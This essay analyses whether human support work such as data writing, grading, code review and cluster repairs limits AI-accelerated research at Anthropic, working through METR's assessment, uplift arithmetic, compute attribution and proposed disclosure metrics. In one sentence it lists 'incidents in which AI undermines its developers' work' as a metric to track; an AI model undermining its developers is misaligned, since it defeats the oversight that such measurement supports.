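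Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. The public has little of the reasoning behind this conclusion. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks, which is where one would look for delays in human data, grading or repairs.

Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of a response to METR, quotes an interviewed researcher who was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". Taken literally, this means that waiting for human data was not a bottleneck for that researcher. But this is one person's view, and someone who designs experiments may not know how long another team spent ordering the data.

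### What Anthropic's chart of automated tasks measures

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures: how much of AI research and development AI performs, how well people oversee the AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. For the first, Anthropic charts how the share of its R&D tasks at different levels of automation has changed. In September, Campbell (2026) reported the most quoted figure, 26 percent, in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

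Forecasters soon extended the trend lines. Lifland and colleagues projected a Superhuman AI Researcher in late 2027. Mowshowitz quotes a similar extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

The 26% is not the share of research work that AI has automated. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and had no effect on the rest, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. METR's estimate implies a much larger labor uplift, so most of the benefit must come from tasks that people still lead and AI speeds up. The chart's lower levels are therefore as important as its top one.

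Work that AI leads can also have to wait for a human contribution. In June, Anthropic described a project of this kind, in which AI agents studied how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had recovered 23% of the possible improvement in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and recovered 97% over 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing, though the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. A laboratory that wanted to run a hundred more such projects would need a new problem and rubric for each, and Anthropic doesn't say how long these took to prepare.

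A straight-line extrapolation may also be wrong about when the process will end. Companies presumably delegate the easiest tasks first, so the last quarter of tasks may take longer to hand over than the first. But better models could speed this up by doing more of the delegating themselves. And if the chart covers only tasks done by Anthropic's staff, it could reach 100% even while suppliers' contractors were doing more work than ever.

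### Has human support work held anything up?

People still wrote training tasks, built environments, repaired clusters and checked results during the year METR studied. If progress doubled anyway, that work can't have been a severe constraint, and the size of the speed-up puts an upper limit on how severe it was.

If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, as METR estimates, AI alone makes progress 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7, times as fast. The AI Futures Project uses this figure. Greenblatt's formula, with its middle exponents and no extra research compute, converts it into a labor uplift of about 3.8. Under Amdahl's law, work that AI has not sped up at all and that everything else waits for can then have taken at most 1/3.8 of the original time. The table repeats the calculation for other figures in METR's assessment, keeping AI's share at 80%.

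| Overall pace | Pace due to AI alone | Labor uplift | Most that could still be manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3, the low figure that would not surprise METR | 1.2 | 1.7 | 57% |
| 1.4, with all developers included | 1.3 | 2.0 | 49% |
| 1.9, the main benchmark estimate | 1.7 | 3.8 | 26% |
| 3, the high figure that would not surprise METR | 2.6 | 9.3 | 11% |

The last column gives an upper limit on the share of time taken by all unassisted human work, including the researchers' own, so support staff's share must be smaller. The main estimate rules out a pipeline in which half the time was spent waiting for people whom AI didn't help, but a value of 1.4 rules out very little.

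*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues for a higher uplift. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. If software alone has to double the pace of overall progress, it must improve roughly two to three times as fast. If labor and experiments matter about equally, labor has to grow by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so Cotra's guess for today's uplift is around 10. In the table's terms, that would leave at most 10% of the original time for everything that is still manual.

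Anthropic's employees informally report an uplift of about 12, which fits Cotra's estimate, but such reports are a weak check on it. In March, 130 Anthropic researchers gave a median estimate of about four, and Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In an earlier review, METR (2026) found that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a no.

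Another reason to think the work has not been a constraint is that developers could buy more of it. The rate of spending through Mercor almost quadrupled in the first ten months of 2026. That spending came from many customers, so it doesn't show what Anthropic did, but it is consistent with the industry hiring more people to keep pace with faster research. This supports METR's finding of no obvious bottleneck, but it also means the finding is not evidence that the labor has gone away.

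None of this settles what happens at higher levels of automation. Suppose a unit of progress used to take 100 hours and now takes 26, of which five are support work that nobody has managed to automate or do in advance. Those five hours are 19% of the total. A measurement taken today would look almost the same without them, and a researcher asked about bottlenecks could honestly fail to mention them. When the uplift reaches 15, the total is under seven hours, and the same five hours make up three quarters of it. The uplift can never pass 20, so by the same formula overall progress stays below about 3.8 times the old pace unless the company adds research compute.

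Code review is a likely candidate for the work left to humans. Anthropic expects its staff to stop writing code and only review it, and warns that reviewing will become the bottleneck if people can't keep up with what Claude produces. An automated reviewer now also reads every proposed change, and Anthropic estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Anthropic would have needed another way to find the rest.

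METR's measure may also miss the human work that is hardest to remove. It covers well-specified tasks, whose results software can usually check. When no program can distinguish a good answer from a bad one, developers still depend on experts to write rubrics and look for new faults. Anthropic could therefore double its pace on tasks that software can check, with little extra human work, while making slower progress on tasks that need expert review.

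In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability. This is mostly a claim about the world outside AI companies. Anthropic's researchers can use a new model on the day it is ready, while a hospital has to change its procedures, train its staff and decide who is liable. METR's result is compatible with that view, since a company can develop AI twice as fast without its customers adopting it twice as fast.

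### How much of the acceleration is due to computing

Tadepalli disputes METR's division of the credit. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not faster growth in research compute, which Anthropic had good reason to expand as AI made its researchers more productive. Under Greenblatt's exponents, if labor and research compute increased equally, AI labor would get 55% of the credit and research compute 45%. Applying that split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the whole acceleration to AI, less than half, and 36% to research compute. Other factors account for the remaining 20%.

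The weak point is the assumption that Anthropic could expand its research computing as easily as AI expanded its labor. Chips are scarce, and any used for experiments can't be used for training or to serve customers. Barlark reports that, according to Tadepalli, AI could account for the full 80% only if either each doubling of research compute made the next unit about 2.5 times as expensive, or Anthropic had made less than a third of the sensible adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli finds the second hard to believe of a company so focused on the problem.

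*Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Spending that has quadrupled every year for several years explains rapid progress, but explaining an acceleration would require research compute to have grown faster than before. The published total can't show whether it did, because it includes the cost of serving customers. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the work midway, according to Bot Mutiny, before METR had reached a conclusion.

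Part of the disagreement is about how to divide credit between AI and compute. If the extra experiments were worth running only because AI had made researchers faster, it is reasonable to credit AI with their results. A forecaster still has to separate the two contributions, because a company can run out of chips while its AI continues to improve. Tadepalli also concludes that rules limiting research compute would slow progress more than METR's division of the credit suggests.

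The dispute also affects the evidence on human support. If research compute rose in step with labor, an uplift of about 2.1, rather than 3.8, would be enough to produce the speed-up METR attributes to AI. Work that is still manual could then have taken up to 48% of the original time, rather than 26%. The more compute contributed to the acceleration, the less one can infer from the doubled pace about how much of a constraint people have been.

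### Figures that companies could publish

*When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, concluded that existing evidence was insufficient to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. Nearly all the useful information came from what companies chose to release. The report also warned that an intelligence explosion might be hard to detect or rule out in advance. Anthropic's chart and METR's assessment have since improved the evidence, but both depended on cooperation from Anthropic, which also decided how much of METR's evidence the public would see.

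The March 2026 paper *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes metrics that companies and outside groups could track. The metrics include how researchers divide their time, incidents in which AI undermines its developers' work, and the share of research spending that goes to capital, mainly computers, instead of labor. A rising capital share would suggest that machines are replacing people.

How a company classifies its contractors could distort that last figure. For example, a hypothetical company spends $10 billion on computing, $2 billion on its own staff and $1 billion on human-made training data. Capital is 77% of spending if the data counts as labor, 83% if the data is left out, and 85% if it counts as a capital asset. A company that replaced some of its staff with outside contractors could therefore appear to be automating. Measures of researchers' time have a similar gap because they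 leave out everyone who isn't a researcher.

Three further figures would show whether support work is becoming a constraint.

| Figure | What a company would record | What it would help to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor hours per model | Paid hours at suppliers and in-house, by type of work, for each major model | Whether human labor per model is falling or the work has only moved to suppliers |
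| Interventions per run | Each time a person restarts, corrects or takes over a training run or agent, and how long it takes | Whether AI and other software are replacing operators |
| Waiting time by cause | How long a project stands still, and whether it is waiting for computing, data, review, repairs or a decision | Which work limits the speed of research |

Some of this would be easy to collect. Meta has published counts of manual restarts for two of its training runs. Anthropic says that the rate at which its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude in the middle of a task has fallen steadily for a year, so it evidently already tracks something close to an intervention rate. Suppliers have to record contractors' hours to pay them, although these records would omit unpaid hours. For now, outsiders can only estimate labor from a supplier's revenue, which gives a total for all its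 customers, not for a particular model.

Companies would have reason to object, since a sudden order for 50,000 hours of tax law work would show competitors what the next model is meant to be good at. Totals rounded to the nearest hundred thousand hours and published six months after a release would reveal much less. Outside evaluators could also see the details and publish only a summary. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organizations, with access to its internal systems, to monitor measures like the ones it has proposed. Waiting time would be a natural measure to add.

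Waiting time is the hardest of the three to record and the most useful for a forecast. A company's projects might take 2,000 project-days in one quarter, including 60 spent waiting for human-written tasks or grades. At 3% of the total, the wait probably wouldn't look like a bottleneck. A year later, AI might have cut the same amount of research to 600 project-days while the wait stayed at 60. The wait would then be 10% of the total, even though no one was working more slowly and the contractor workforce hadn't changed. A forecaster with both figures could see the constraint several doublings of research speed before it prevented further speedup.
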